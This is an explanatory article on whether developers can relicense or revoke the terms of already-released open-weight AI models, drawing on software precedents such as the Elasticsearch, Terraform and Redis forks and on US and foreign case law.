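# Can developers tighten the terms of AI models they have already released?

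## How licenses and forks work for software and for AI models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without the developer's involvement. A license published with the weights sets out what people may do with them. Developers sometimes want to change those terms later, for example to charge companies that sell access to the model or to ban certain uses. They may also want to remove the model from the internet altogether.

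The same basic rules govern releases of software and AI models, but people have argued over them for longer in software, where companies began tightening their terms earlier. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that companies had moved from open-source licenses to more restrictive ones since 2018. In a few cases, other developers copied the last open version and kept developing it without the company, as Valkey did with the database Redis.

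### What a license permits

By default, copyright gives the author of a piece of code exclusive control over it. Nobody else may copy, modify or distribute the code without risking a lawsuit, and according to Open Source Guides' *Understanding the legal implications of open source* this holds even when the code sits on a public web page. A license is the author's permission to do some of these things, on stated conditions. The permission attaches to a particular copy or version. It contains no promise about the next one. (Whether copyright covers model weights at all is unsettled, but developers attach licenses to them as if it did.)

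Permissive licenses such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, including commercial use and resale, as long as copies include the license text and copyright notice. Copyleft licenses such as the GPL also require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. The AGPL extends this requirement to anyone who runs a modified version on a server for others to use.

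Source-available licenses let people read the code, and often use and change it, but forbid or burden some uses, usually competing services. The Open Source Initiative, the body that keeps the standard definition of open source, does not count them as open source. Two of them come up repeatedly in the software disputes:

- The Server Side Public License (SSPL) lets a company sell the software as a service only if it publishes the source code of everything it uses to run that service, down to the backup and monitoring tools, as MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ* explains.
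- The Business Source License allows non-production use plus whatever production use the licensor adds, and SPDX's *Business Source License 1.1* gives each version at most four years before it passes to an open-source license.

The SSPL allows hosting. However, the law firm Goodwin, in *Moving Away From Open Source* (2024), describes the burden of complying as heavy enough that many would-be hosts will buy a commercial license instead, which is largely the license's purpose.

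### Relicensing and revocation

Suppose a company publishes version 1 of a database under the MIT license. Two years later, it publishes version 2 under a license that forbids others from selling the database as a hosted service.

Ana downloaded version 1 when it came out and has built a hosting business on it. She may continue that business, and she may also modify version 1, sell copies and pass it to others if she keeps the MIT text and the copyright notice. She may not copy a new feature or bug fix from version 2 into her service, because the new terms cover that work. Ben, who arrives after the change, may use version 2 inside his own firm but may not sell hosting of it. If he gets version 1 from Ana or an old archive, he has the same rights to it as she does.

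When a developer relicenses software, later versions come under new terms and earlier copies keep their old ones. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Two Kinds of “Relicensing”*, says the new license applies to the "diff", the difference between the old release and the new one. For example, versions of MongoDB's community database released before October 16, 2018 stay under the AGPL, and those released from that date on are under the SSPL.

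A company can also announce new terms for an old version. Mitchell points out that the new license is then added alongside the old one, and users can choose either. Many projects did this when version 3 of the GPL appeared, offering old releases under version 2 or version 3. So a headline about a company "changing the license" of something already published may mean only that users now have a second license to choose from.

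To revoke the license instead, the company would tell Ana and Ben that their MIT permission for version 1 ends today. If the law upheld that, neither of them would have a license to version 1, and the company could offer a replacement on any terms it liked. Apache 2.0 rules this out by calling its grant irrevocable. The MIT and BSD licenses don't address revocation, and Mitchell reports that lawyers who have discussed it tend to conclude that revoking such a grant at will is hard or practically impossible. None of the well-known software companies tried this, and they announced new terms for new work instead.

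A license can still end for someone who breaks its conditions. Under the Business Source License, a violation terminates the violator's rights to the current version and all other versions.

### Who can change a license

Contributors own the copyright in what they write unless their employer owns it or they have agreed otherwise. A sole author, or a company whose employees wrote everything, can therefore release the next version under any terms.

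When a project has outside contributors, the company's ability to tighten the terms depends heavily on the old license. Under a permissive license, contributors have in effect already allowed their code to go into a product with stricter terms, as long as the notices stay in place. A copyleft license gives no such permission, so the company has to get each contributor's consent or remove that contributor's code. This is very laborious for a big, old project. Open Source Guides notes that Mozilla needed from 2001 to 2006 to relicense Firefox, Thunderbird and related software, and that seeking consent can involve tracking down contributors' heirs.

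A contributor license agreement saves the company from having to track down past contributors for permission. Each outside contributor signs it before the project accepts their code, and it can give the company rights broad enough to change the license later. Some projects have gone further and asked contributors to assign their copyright outright. These agreements aren't always meant to prepare for closing the code. The Linux Foundation's *Contributor License Agreements (CLAs)* gives a milder reason, which is to allow a move to a different open-source license in the future. Even so, the agreement lets one party make the decision. Foster adds that the company must also control the project's governance so that it can decide alone, a condition that is more about management than law.

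### What a fork keeps and what it loses

A hard fork is an independent continuation of a project from an earlier version, under different management. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, also uses "fork" for the personal copy a programmer makes to propose changes to the original. There are millions of these copies, and hardly any compete with another project. From here on, "fork" means a hard fork.

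The fork starts from the code of the last version with acceptable terms and keeps that version's license. In the example above, Ana and a few other hosting companies could continue version 1 as a separate database under the MIT license for as long as they wanted to maintain it.

Robertson (2026), in *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?*, compared seven forks, from Joomla's split from Mambo in 2005 to Valkey in 2024. All seven kept the code, but none took the name, the trademark or the main web domain. Robertson also found that a fork can still depend on the original project's update channel, the server that installed copies check for new versions. ClassicPress, which split from the website software WordPress in 2018, has its own code and leadership but still checks WordPress.org for plugin updates.

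A fork also starts without the original company's paid staff. Forking is free, but someone has to pay for the work that follows. In two of Foster's three case studies, the search engine Elasticsearch and the infrastructure tool Terraform, the original company's employees had written almost all the code, and the forks had to start with new people.

### What an open-weight release contains

Most developers publish their models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts them in repositories, which are folders with a recorded history of changes. A typical release has several parts.

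The weights are the large files that people mainly come for. To work, they need the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. There is usually also some code for running the model. The model card describes intended uses, limitations and test results. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, machine-readable fields at the top of the card include a license label and the name of any base model from which the model was derived. The full license text, if the developer included it, is in a separate file. Hugging Face also keeps the commit history, so while the repository is up, a visitor can look for the date a license file changed.

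A single license may not suit every part of a model release. The submission in the Open Source Initiative's *For Approval* thread on OpenMDW, a new license for models, argues that weights, documentation and software can fall under different and overlapping kinds of rights, while older licenses were written mainly for software. OpenMDW addresses this by defining "Model Materials" to include the model and everything supplied with it.

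Developers who release a model's weights often don't release its training data or training code. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" models. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive terms and code for running the models but not for training them.

Models are also often released without the text of the license they name. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. They found that 95.8% lacked the full license text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among the software applications built on such models, 74.2% had both. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the label alone leaves the user's rights uncertain, since the grant and its conditions are in the text. Because the developer can edit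 the label, it is also weak evidence for anyone who later has to show what terms came with a copy. Saving the license file with the weights would be a simple precaution.

### How copies spread

Each download of a model is a complete working copy. Some people repost the same files elsewhere (a mirror). Others make derivative models by training the original further on their own data (a fine-tune), publishing a small add-on that changes its behavior (an adapter), compressing it to run on cheaper machines (quantization), or combining it with other models (a merge).

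*Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry, reports that Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on November 23, 2026. A Meta employee interviewed for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) said that Llama models and their derivatives had been downloaded 650 million times, and that users had uploaded about 60,000 fine-tuned versions. The employee called these derivative models "forks", but very few of them are rival projects under new management.

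Even an ordinary release can have many descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 146 derivatives of one of IBM's Granite models over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model; the rest were made from other derivatives. The count includes only relationships that uploaders documented, and more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage, according to an earlier mapping project cited in *modelDNA* (2026).

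Laufer and colleagues found that license labels also drift from restrictive terms toward permissive or copyleft ones as models pass from parent to child, sometimes in conflict with the parent's license. Someone who relabels a model cannot grant permissions they never had, but a user three generations down may see only the new label and not know about the original developer's conditions.

### Why one developer usually holds the rights

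Each change accepted into community software can add another copyright holder, but models mostly don't gain owners this way. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) describes models as static outputs of a training process, rarely updated after release. A line of code has an identifiable author who can defend or rewrite it, whereas nobody can tell which numbers in a set of weights are theirs. Training is also expensive, which keeps the core work inside a single organization. Outsiders build on the released model in their own repositories, and their work does not become part of the original file.

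For a typical company model, whatever rights exist in the weights probably belong to the company, and it has no outside contributors to track down before changing the license. Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*, for example, announced new terms for a whole published family of models, including compressed versions, effective the same day. Exceptions include BLOOM, which was produced by the BigScience Workshop with more than 1,000 volunteers, and OpenGPT-X, a project shared by ten German organizations.

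Releasing a new version under a stricter license can also do more for a model developer than for a software developer. A new version of a program usually contains most of the old code, so the stricter license covers only what has changed. If a developer trains its next model from scratch, the stricter license covers the entire file because all of it is new. Developers have both tightened and loosened terms between versions. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot gave its K3 model a more restrictive license than K2, while Alibaba opened a smaller version of its previously closed Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0.

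### Commercial limits, use restrictions and withdrawal

"Tightening the terms" can mean three quite different things, and a developer may want one without the others.

Commercial limits determine who has to pay. Llama's license, for example, requires users above certain size thresholds to get a special license from Meta. Developers usually aim these limits at hosted model services, which run the model on their own computers and sell access to it. These services advertise what they offer, so the developer can generally find out which ones use its model and bill them or threaten legal action.

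Use restrictions forbid certain purposes, such as surveillance or producing misinformation, whether or not the use is commercial. They have become more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) shows that models whose licenses include acceptable-use policies have taken a share of the downloads that once went to models without such conditions. These clauses are meant to apply to everyone with a copy, including people who run the model at home, where the developer can't observe how they use it.

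Withdrawal means that the developer removes the model from the places where it was offered, without changing the license. Ana keeps her copy, and she keeps the permission that came with it unless the developer also succeeds in revoking it. Withdrawal does affect how easily the next person can find a copy. Mitchell wonders whether lawyers underestimate this effect for software, now that so much of it reaches users through a few central repositories. The same doubt applies to weights, since so many models are on one site.

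## The view that rights already granted cannot be taken back

Open-source lawyers generally hold that a developer cannot revoke a license from someone who already has a copy of the program and complies with the license. If the same holds for models, a developer who regrets an MIT release cannot make existing users infringers. That is probably right for most people who have a copy, but the view is less secure than it sounds because the default rule in US law favors the developer.

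The default applies to bare licenses, which are permissions the owner gives without getting anything in return. Cowan, a participant in the Open Source Initiative's mailing lists, compares them in *Companies that encourage license violations* to permission to enter someone's land, which the owner can end at will. Cowan thinks the vast majority of free software licenses are bare licenses. Mitchell accepts the general rule that a license is "revocable at will" but argues that open-source licenses are nearly always exceptions. They may be exceptions because of their wording, because of contract law, or because people have relied on them.

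### Licenses whose wording limits revocation

The argument against revocation is easiest to make for Apache 2.0, whose grant is expressly irrevocable. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found Apache 2.0 on 223 of them, so the developers of a large share of popular models have given up revocation in writing. A skeptic could still question why the promise binds a developer who received nothing for it. But a developer who published the word "irrevocable" would struggle to persuade a judge that users should have expected a revocation.

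Version 2 of the GPL, which covers the Linux kernel, does not contain the word "irrevocable". In 2018 the Linux project adopted a code of conduct, and a few people suggested that contributors who rejected it might withdraw the license to their code. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Conservancy Adds Expanded Section To Copyleft Guide On GPLv2 Irrevocability* (2018) presented a response by the Conservancy's outside lawyer, Pamela Chestek.

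Chestek's analysis, which the Software Freedom Conservancy added to its guide to the GPL, combines three sections of the license. Under section 5, anyone who modifies the program accepts the license, and a contributor has by definition modified it. Under section 6, everyone who receives the program automatically gets a license from the original licensor. Section 4 protects the licenses of people who have received copies "so long as such parties remain in full compliance". Chestek reads these terms as a promise by the contributor not to cut off compliant users.

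A pseudonymous poster replied on the kernel mailing list the next day. In *Under US copyright, permission regarding a GPL version 2 licensed work*, vweforwd (2018) pointed out that the sentence in section 4 follows one about licensees who break the rules. In that context, it means that if Ana violates the GPL and loses her license, the people she gave copies to keep theirs. It would then not apply to a copyright holder who changes their mind. vweforwd also took the explicit promise against rescission in version 3 of the GPL as a sign that version 2 lacked one.

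The wording is broad enough for Chestek's reading, but vweforwd's fits the paragraph better. The argument from section 5 also helps little with models, because it applies to contributors who built on someone else's GPL code. A company that trains a model from scratch and publishes the weights has modified nobody's work, so it has never accepted the license as a user. But Chestek didn't rely on the text alone, and the second half of the analysis assumes for the sake of argument that the textual case fails.

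### Contract and reliance

Neither side can back out of a contract just because it wants to. For a contract to be binding, US law generally requires each side to give something, called consideration. Someone who downloads a model for free pays no money, so something else would have to count. One participant in the mailing-list thread *When can licenses be revoked?* suggested that any obligation on the user is likely to count, even accepting the clause that limits the developer's liability. The objection is that a user who meets a license's conditions is only respecting the developer's copyright, which the law already required.

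US courts have treated open-source licenses as enforceable. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a programmer could enforce the conditions of a free license through copyright law. According to Red Hat's *Software licensing train wreck averted*, the court found that requirements such as disclosing changes deserved legal recognition even though they took the place of payment. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), Artifex, which owned the program Ghostscript, sued Hancom for allegedly shipping it without following the GPL. The law firm WSGR reports that Hancom denied having entered a contract because it had never signed one. The court let both the contract and copyright claims proceed, according to National Law Review's *Important Open Source Ruling Confirms Enforceability of Dual-Licensing and Breach of GPL* (2017).

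In both cases, though, the copyright owner argued that the license was binding, so neither court had to decide whether it also bound the owner. Chestek concedes in a footnote that *Jacobsen* is the only known decision to analyze consideration in any depth, and that someone could perhaps challenge it on the right facts. Chae and colleagues, citing the same case, describe open-source licenses as unilateral grants that don't depend on the user's assent, which sounds more like a bare license than a contract.

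Promissory estoppel can protect a user even if there is no contract. It prevents people from going back on a promise when others have reasonably relied on it and would suffer for having done so. The test varies by state, but Chestek breaks it into four parts:

- The developer made a clear and definite promise.
- The developer could reasonably expect people to act on it.
- The user did act on it, and reasonably.
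- The user would suffer a loss that only enforcing the promise can prevent.

Chestek thinks any widely used software should easily meet this standard, although the loss depends on the user. Some businesses that run on Linux, for example, could fail if they lost it. A model's user may have paid to fine-tune it or designed a product around its behavior.

### Why MIT and BSD are the hard case

Chae and colleagues found the MIT license on 63 of their 500 models and a BSD license on two, so about one popular model in eight has a license that does not mention revocation.

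The silence weakens every argument so far. These licenses have no sentence that protects compliant recipients, and they require so little of users that consideration is harder to find. To apply estoppel, a court would have to read a promise of permanence into a plain grant of permission.

Even a contract might not prevent a developer from taking rights back. Chestek cites a California rule that either side can end a contract with no definable duration on reasonable notice, unless its continuing effect depends on the parties' conduct. The GPL's wording about compliance fits that exception fairly well. The MIT License also has conditions but doesn't state that the permission lasts as long as the user meets them.

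Even so, Mitchell, in *Switching Open Software Terms*, calls taking back such a license from a user who has followed it "dubious and difficult at best". This is partly because the legal doctrines of estoppel and consideration can protect people who reasonably rely on assurances. Old copies also keep circulating with the MIT text attached and no notice of later changes, so people who read that text can justifiably conclude that they may use and redistribute the work.

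Mitchell doesn't rule revocation out. The background rules are general, a particular user's circumstances could matter a lot, and a developer may succeed in some edge cases. Mitchell also wonders whether a big company will someday use its legal budget to back a revocation notice to a competitor, if only to force a delay. Such a notice could be worth sending even if it would eventually fail in court, because a small firm may not be able to pay for years of litigation.

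### Three people with the same model

Suppose the company in the earlier example had published a model under the MIT License. Two years later, it announces on its website that it is revoking the permission. Ana has built a hosting business on the weights. Carla downloaded them before the notice and has never opened the file. Ben downloads them from a mirror a month after the notice. All three have followed the license's conditions.

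Ana's defense is strong because she acted on a written permission, the company could see that people would do so, and she has customers and money at stake. It is less clear how far her protection extends. vweforwd argues that reliance may protect people who use the published version, but that programmers working on the next version would have to stop using the revoked code. By that reasoning, Ana could keep serving her current model but could not train a new derivative from it. She would reply that the license expressly allowed modification and that she planned her business around it, which seems a good answer. A court might also protect her only long enough to switch to another model.

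Carla's position depends on which theory the court adopts. The lawyer McCoy Smith (2025), in *License Review Submission*, states that a developer cannot revoke earlier terms for anyone who received the software under them. If that is the law, Carla is as safe as Ana. But if her protection has to come from estoppel, she has very little, because she has not relied on the license and would lose only a file she never used. She might still have a contract if a court accepts that downloading the file was enough to form one.

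Ben has the weakest defense. Cowan (2003), in *Problems in Open Source Licensing*, divided GPL users in a similar way and thought the developer was "pretty clearly estopped" from acting against those who had already relied on the license. Cowan called users who intended to rely on it in the future "screwed". vweforwd agrees that people who were not yet licensees when the notice came out cannot argue that they relied on the license.

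Ben has two possible answers. If his copy came with the MIT text and he had not heard of the notice, he may have relied on the license as reasonably as anyone else. This answer would fail if the company had written to him personally before he took the copy. The MIT License also allows sublicensing, so if Ana ran the mirror, he could say that his permission came from her. That works only if Ana's rights survived.

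Under Apache 2.0, Ana and Carla would both have strong defenses, and Ben could at least point to an explicit promise in the file he received.

### Attempts to revoke a public license

No court appears to have ruled on an attempt to revoke an open-source license at will. The nearest decision is probably the Federal Court of Australia's *Trumpet Software Pty Ltd v OzEmail Pty Ltd* (1996), which concerned Trumpet Winsock, a popular program for connecting to the internet. It was shareware, which people may try for free but must pay for if they keep it. In March 1995 the internet provider OzEmail asked to give away about 60,000 copies on disks attached to a magazine. The program's author, Peter Tattam, refused by telephone because that version didn't stop working after the trial period. OzEmail downloaded it from a university's public site and distributed it anyway, and did so again in August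 after letters from Tattam's lawyers.

The judge held that OzEmail had given nothing in return for any license it had, and that Trumpet could revoke the license at any time and had done so in the telephone call. He called the idea of a free license that nobody could revoke "surprising" and without foundation.

A developer who wanted to revoke an MIT license would cite this case first. It would help most against someone like Ben who had received a personal warning. It would help less against Ana, because the judge accepted that reliance on a license could prevent its revocation in an appropriate case, and OzEmail never made that argument. OzEmail would have lost anyway, because the judge also found that the shareware license never covered a promotional giveaway and that OzEmail had breached its terms by altering the program. Dundas Lawyers, an Australian firm, notes that a free license is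 not necessarily revocable at will under Australian law, and that termination depends on the circumstances.

A dispute over Dungeons & Dragons more closely resembles the case of a model developer who wants to start charging. The game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, had let others build on its rules for about 20 years under a license that was "perpetual" but not expressly irrevocable. In a leaked draft of a new license, the company proposed charging royalties to large commercial users and declared the old license no longer "authorized". In *Can They Do That?*, on the blog Property, intangible, Chestek thought users could respond with a contract claim or estoppel, but conceded that the publisher's wording might work. Chestek had never seen anyone in open source try to terminate an original grant. The publisher retreated after an outcry, so no court tested the argument.

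Chinese law may be more favorable to users, which matters because developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba are Chinese. In a 2021 case, *Luohe v. Wanyou*, a court held that version 3 of the GPL is a contract. In the OpenAtom Foundation's translation of the judgment (2023), the court treats publishing the software as an offer and using it as acceptance, with no signature needed. This avoids much of the American argument over whether a free license is a contract. However, the case did not involve a revocation, and the court pointed to the GPL user's commitment to share modified source code, which MIT doesn't require. The offer-and-acceptance reasoning also helps Ana more than Ben, who would be trying to accept an offer the developer had already tried to withdraw.

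### The right to terminate after 35 years

US copyright law contains one power of revocation that no license can remove. Section 203 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* lets an author end a license during a five-year period that normally starts 35 years after granting it. The author must give written notice two to ten years before the license ends and record a copy with the Copyright Office. The right applies "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary", so the word "irrevocable" in Apache 2.0 would not block it.

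Congress wrote the statute to help authors who had sold valuable work too cheaply, like the creators of Superman, who received $130 for the character in 1938. Nobody pressures a programmer into choosing the GPL, but Armstrong (2010) argues in *Shrinking the Commons* that the statute's wording still covers GPL, BSD and Creative Commons licenses. Armstrong discusses a proposal that courts treat a public license as a partial abandonment of copyright, which the author could not undo, but doubts that courts would accept it against precedent and the plain text. At the time, no court had considered the question. Armstrong's example was a program released under the GPL on August 25, 1991, whose author could end the license no earlier than August 25, 2026. The earliest termination dates for the oldest open-source software have now started to arrive.

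The right to terminate a license under section 203 hardly matters for models. A license granted in December 2026 could not end this way before December 2061. More importantly, section 203 excludes works made for hire, which include work employees do as part of their jobs. A company whose staff built a model therefore couldn't use the right, although a hobbyist who published a fine-tune might be able to. Even then, people could keep using derivative works made before the termination, though they couldn't make new ones, and rights under foreign law would be unaffected. *Copyright Reversion* (2025) also describes how hard it is to meet the formalities for termination, and the statute requires the author to serve notice on the grantee, who under a public license could be anyone with a copy.

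### What a court would have to decide

The most useful ruling would come from a US appeals court, in a case where a developer had clearly revoked an MIT license and then sued a user who had followed its terms. If the court held that the license is a contract that lasts as long as the user complies, Ana and Carla would both be safe. A ruling based only on estoppel would settle much less, since it would depend on what that user had spent and known. The court would also have to address people who take a copy after the revocation notice, and a case brought by someone like Ana might never raise that issue.

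Whether copyright covers model weights is unsettled. Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than source code to qualify, because copyright requires a human author. If weights don't qualify, users never needed the developer's permission under copyright law, so revoking it would change nothing. The developer would have to sue for breach of contract instead. To do that, it would first have to argue that the MIT License is a contract, which is also the users' best argument against revocation.

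## The view that forks defeat restrictive licenses

If a company can't take back an old license, its users can keep the old version. But a program that nobody updates gradually loses its value, so they also need someone to maintain it. People who think restrictive licenses backfire point out that the companies best able to maintain it are often the ones the new license targets.

Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis all tightened their terms to deal with companies that sold competing products or services. A hobbyist who objects can't do much, but Amazon can assign engineers to a fork, move its customers over and pay the original company nothing. The original company then has a well-funded rival built on its own code, and may also lose outside contributors and some users. In Foster's account, investors worry about a company's profits, the company restricts its license, and the people it has shut out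 start a fork if they have enough support to maintain one.

Most license changes don't lead to a fork, but these three did. The forks clearly let large hosts avoid the new terms, but it is much less clear that they forced companies to return to open-source licenses.

### Elasticsearch and OpenSearch

Companies use Elasticsearch to search through documents and logs. In 2018 its developer, Elastic, promised never to change the license of its Apache 2.0 code. In January 2021 the company announced that, from version 7.11, users would have to choose between the SSPL and Elastic's own source-available license.

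Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II* attributes the license change to cloud companies selling Elasticsearch as a service "without contributing back", which diverted money that Elastic would have reinvested in the product. Elastic also complained that others had misused its trademarks. Its main target was the Amazon Elasticsearch Service, whose name, in Elastic's view, confused customers about whose product they were buying.

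Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced a fork a week later in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*. AWS said it would start from version 7.10, the last one under Apache 2.0, and told customers that the license change didn't affect any of the 18 versions of Elasticsearch it already offered. It launched the fork as OpenSearch on April 12, 2021, and owned it until September 2024, when it handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.

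### Terraform and OpenTofu

HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers and networks that engineers describe in code. On August 10, 2023, HashiCorp changed Terraform's license from the Mozilla Public License, an open-source license with mild copyleft, to the Business Source License. According to Foster, HashiCorp wanted to make it harder for other companies to compete with it without putting similar effort into the software.

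Terraform's users first asked HashiCorp to return to an open-source license, in a manifesto supported by more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals. HashiCorp kept the new license, and on September 5, less than four weeks after the license change, the Linux Foundation launched a fork called OpenTofu under the Mozilla license.

Small firms did most of the work on this fork, and no cloud giant led it. One of these firms was Spacelift, a startup whose product helps customers run Terraform and similar tools. They had far less money than Amazon, but their businesses depended much more on the outcome.

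### Redis and Valkey

Redis is a database that keeps data in memory for fast access. The company behind it, also called Redis, said in 2018 that the core program would always stay under the BSD license. On March 20, 2024, it announced that versions from 7.4 on would be available under either the SSPL or its own Redis Source Available License, which forbids selling the software as a managed service.

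In *Redis Adopts Dual Source-Available Licensing* (2024), Redis explained that most commercial sales of Redis went through the largest cloud providers. Under the new terms, those providers would need an agreement with the company to offer new versions. Redis also began to require a contributor license agreement. The old license was permissive, so Redis had not needed a contributor agreement to tighten the terms.

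Eight days later, the Linux Foundation (2024) announced Valkey, a fork of Redis 7.2.4 under the BSD license. AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap supported it. Co-founder Madelyn Olson of AWS had spent four years on the core team that ran the open-source Redis project. By mid-April, seven more organizations had joined, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Verizon, according to the Linux Foundation's *Valkey Community Announces Release Candidate Amid Growing Support* (2024).

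Microsoft said in Redis's announcement that it would continue to work with the company on Microsoft's Redis service. Redis therefore kept one of the three biggest American cloud providers as a partner under the new license, while the other two backed a competitor.

### Who wrote the code before and after

Foster's 2024 study examined what happened to the developers. Foster collected the commits (recorded changes to the code) in the main repository of each original project and each fork. Foster identified many of the contributors' employers from email addresses and GitHub profiles, and others by searching LinkedIn and asking people involved. To keep this manageable, Foster focused on people who had made at least ten commits in a period, or five in the smaller projects.

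The table shows these regular contributors' share of all commits. The "before" figures cover the year before the license change, and the "after" figures cover the following year (six months for Redis).

| Project | Company employees, before | Outsiders, before | Company employees, after | Outsiders, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 92% | 1% (3 people) | 91% | 1% (2 people) |
| Terraform | 82% | 1% (2 people) | 91% | 1% (2 people) |
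| Redis | 28% | 54% (12 people) | 74% | none |

Redis lost all its regular outside contributors, most of whom moved to Valkey. They had worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson. In its first six months, Valkey had 29 regular contributors from ten organizations, including 18 who had contributed to Redis. Foster later extended the count to a full year, and *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (2026) reports a total of 52 people at 13 companies, including 22 who had contributed to Redis.

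The 54% figure probably overstates how much of Redis outsiders had written. Redis employees added 80% of the new lines of code that year, although a few very large changes inflated that number. Commits vary greatly in size, so neither measure is a good guide to effort on its own. But a dozen experienced people had clearly been doing a lot of the routine work.

Visser (2025), in *Community Erosion Post License Change*, counted everyone who had made at least one commit to Redis in roughly the four months before the fork. Of those 24 people, nine made no commits in the following year, two committed less often and 13 committed more often. Visser's employer, Percona, sells support for Valkey and has an interest in showing that Redis suffered, but the figures do not look like a general collapse. Redis's own employees worked more after the outsiders left.

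Elastic and HashiCorp had almost no regular outside contributors to lose. In *Before and After the Switch*, Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link (2026) found that activity in four company-controlled projects, including Terraform and MongoDB, was stable or fell modestly in the year after the license change, with no mass exodus of outside core contributors. They think relicensing may stall a community's growth, which would be a real loss, but a much smaller one than Redis suffered. Redis's loss of developers is therefore a warning mainly to companies that depend on outside contributors.

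The forks of Elasticsearch and Terraform support the backfire view in a different way. Many earlier successful forks, such as LibreOffice and MariaDB, had leaders who already knew the code. OpenSearch, the Elasticsearch fork, had only a little of this experience. Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before the license change later worked on OpenSearch, including five Amazon employees and one person who had left Elastic for Amazon.

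OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, had 31 regular contributors in its first year. They came from 11 organizations, and none had contributed to Terraform before. Ten Spacelift employees wrote more than half of the new lines of code. A company whose own staff wrote all its code can therefore still face a fork if someone else is willing to pay people to learn that code.

Foster chose these three cases because each had produced a lasting fork, so they can't show how likely a fork is. Commits also leave out planning, user support and other work that a project needs.

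### Accusations of freeriding

The three companies defended their decisions with much the same argument, that others were profiting from the software without doing or paying their share. Foster and the information systems researcher Matt Germonprez examined this argument in *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), published in *Information Systems Journal*. For the same three pairs of projects, they used netnography, a way of studying communities through what their members do and write online.

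Foster and Germonprez argue that companies use accusations of freeriding to justify changing a project's rules on their own and all at once. They connect these changes to rebellion, in which members reconsider their place in the project and put their effort elsewhere. In the 2026 presentation, Foster describes a fork as a way for people with less power to take control of how a project is run. Amazon is a powerful company, but inside the Redis project neither it nor its engineers could stop the license change, whatever they had contributed.

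AWS rejected Elastic's accusation. It cited nine sets of changes it had offered to Elasticsearch and more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the search library on which Elasticsearch depends. AWS did contribute, but Elastic's complaint was reasonable when those contributions are compared with the 6,477 commits that Elastic's regular staff contributors made to Elasticsearch in the year before the change.

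Redis's complaint is harder to assess. The company said it had sponsored "the bulk of development", which is true by lines of code but false by number of commits. Its stronger argument was about money. Foster and Germonprez (2026), in *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source*, explain that cloud providers can profit from software they don't own by combining it with hosting, support, integration and scale. A cloud company can therefore write much of the code and still take what the original company considers an unfair share of the revenue.

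A company can easily confuse outsiders who contribute no work to a project with those who share no revenue from it, and one that does so risks offending the people it most needs. Engineers at Ericsson or Tencent who had spent years improving Redis would have been unlikely to accept that outsiders were exploiting it, and they knew enough to continue the project elsewhere.

A company can provoke a fork without changing its license. Foster and Germonprez describe what happened to Puppet, a tool for managing servers. Its owner, Perforce, kept the Apache 2.0 license but decided to publish open-source code less often, leaving the public version several releases behind the commercial one. Users responded in January 2025 with a fork called OpenVox. This suggests that they were reacting to the company's decision to restrict access, not just to the wording of a license.

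### Whether the forks have lasted

RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) compared activity in Valkey and Redis and found that Valkey had kept its momentum, though forks often lose theirs once the initial anger fades. In all but two months of 2025, Valkey had slightly more commits than Redis. It also had more active contributors, though usually fewer than ten more, and they came from more organizations. Amazon, Google and Percona are customers of RedMonk, an analyst firm, but Redis is not. RedMonk warns that commits do not show which database people use.

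Visser found a wider gap in pull requests, which are changes that developers propose for a project. Valkey averaged 80 a month in 2025, while Redis averaged 42. In these figures, a corrected typo counts as much as a major feature.

Estimates of the size of Valkey's community also depend on how much a company must contribute to be counted. Lorusso (2025), in *Forking Ahead* on the Linux Foundation's site, reports nearly 50 contributing companies after the project's first year. Foster found 13 with people who had made at least five commits in about the same period. Most of the companies in Lorusso's count have probably done very little of the work. Amazon had by far the most contributors in RedMonk's data, with 30, so Valkey would suffer if Amazon withdrew, though less than a project that lost its only backer.

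OpenSearch's contributor base broadened slowly while Amazon owned the project. Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the added lines in its first year and 63% in the year before it moved to the Linux Foundation. Six regular contributors from outside Amazon wrote 11% in that later year, and one employee of the database company Aiven wrote most of that.

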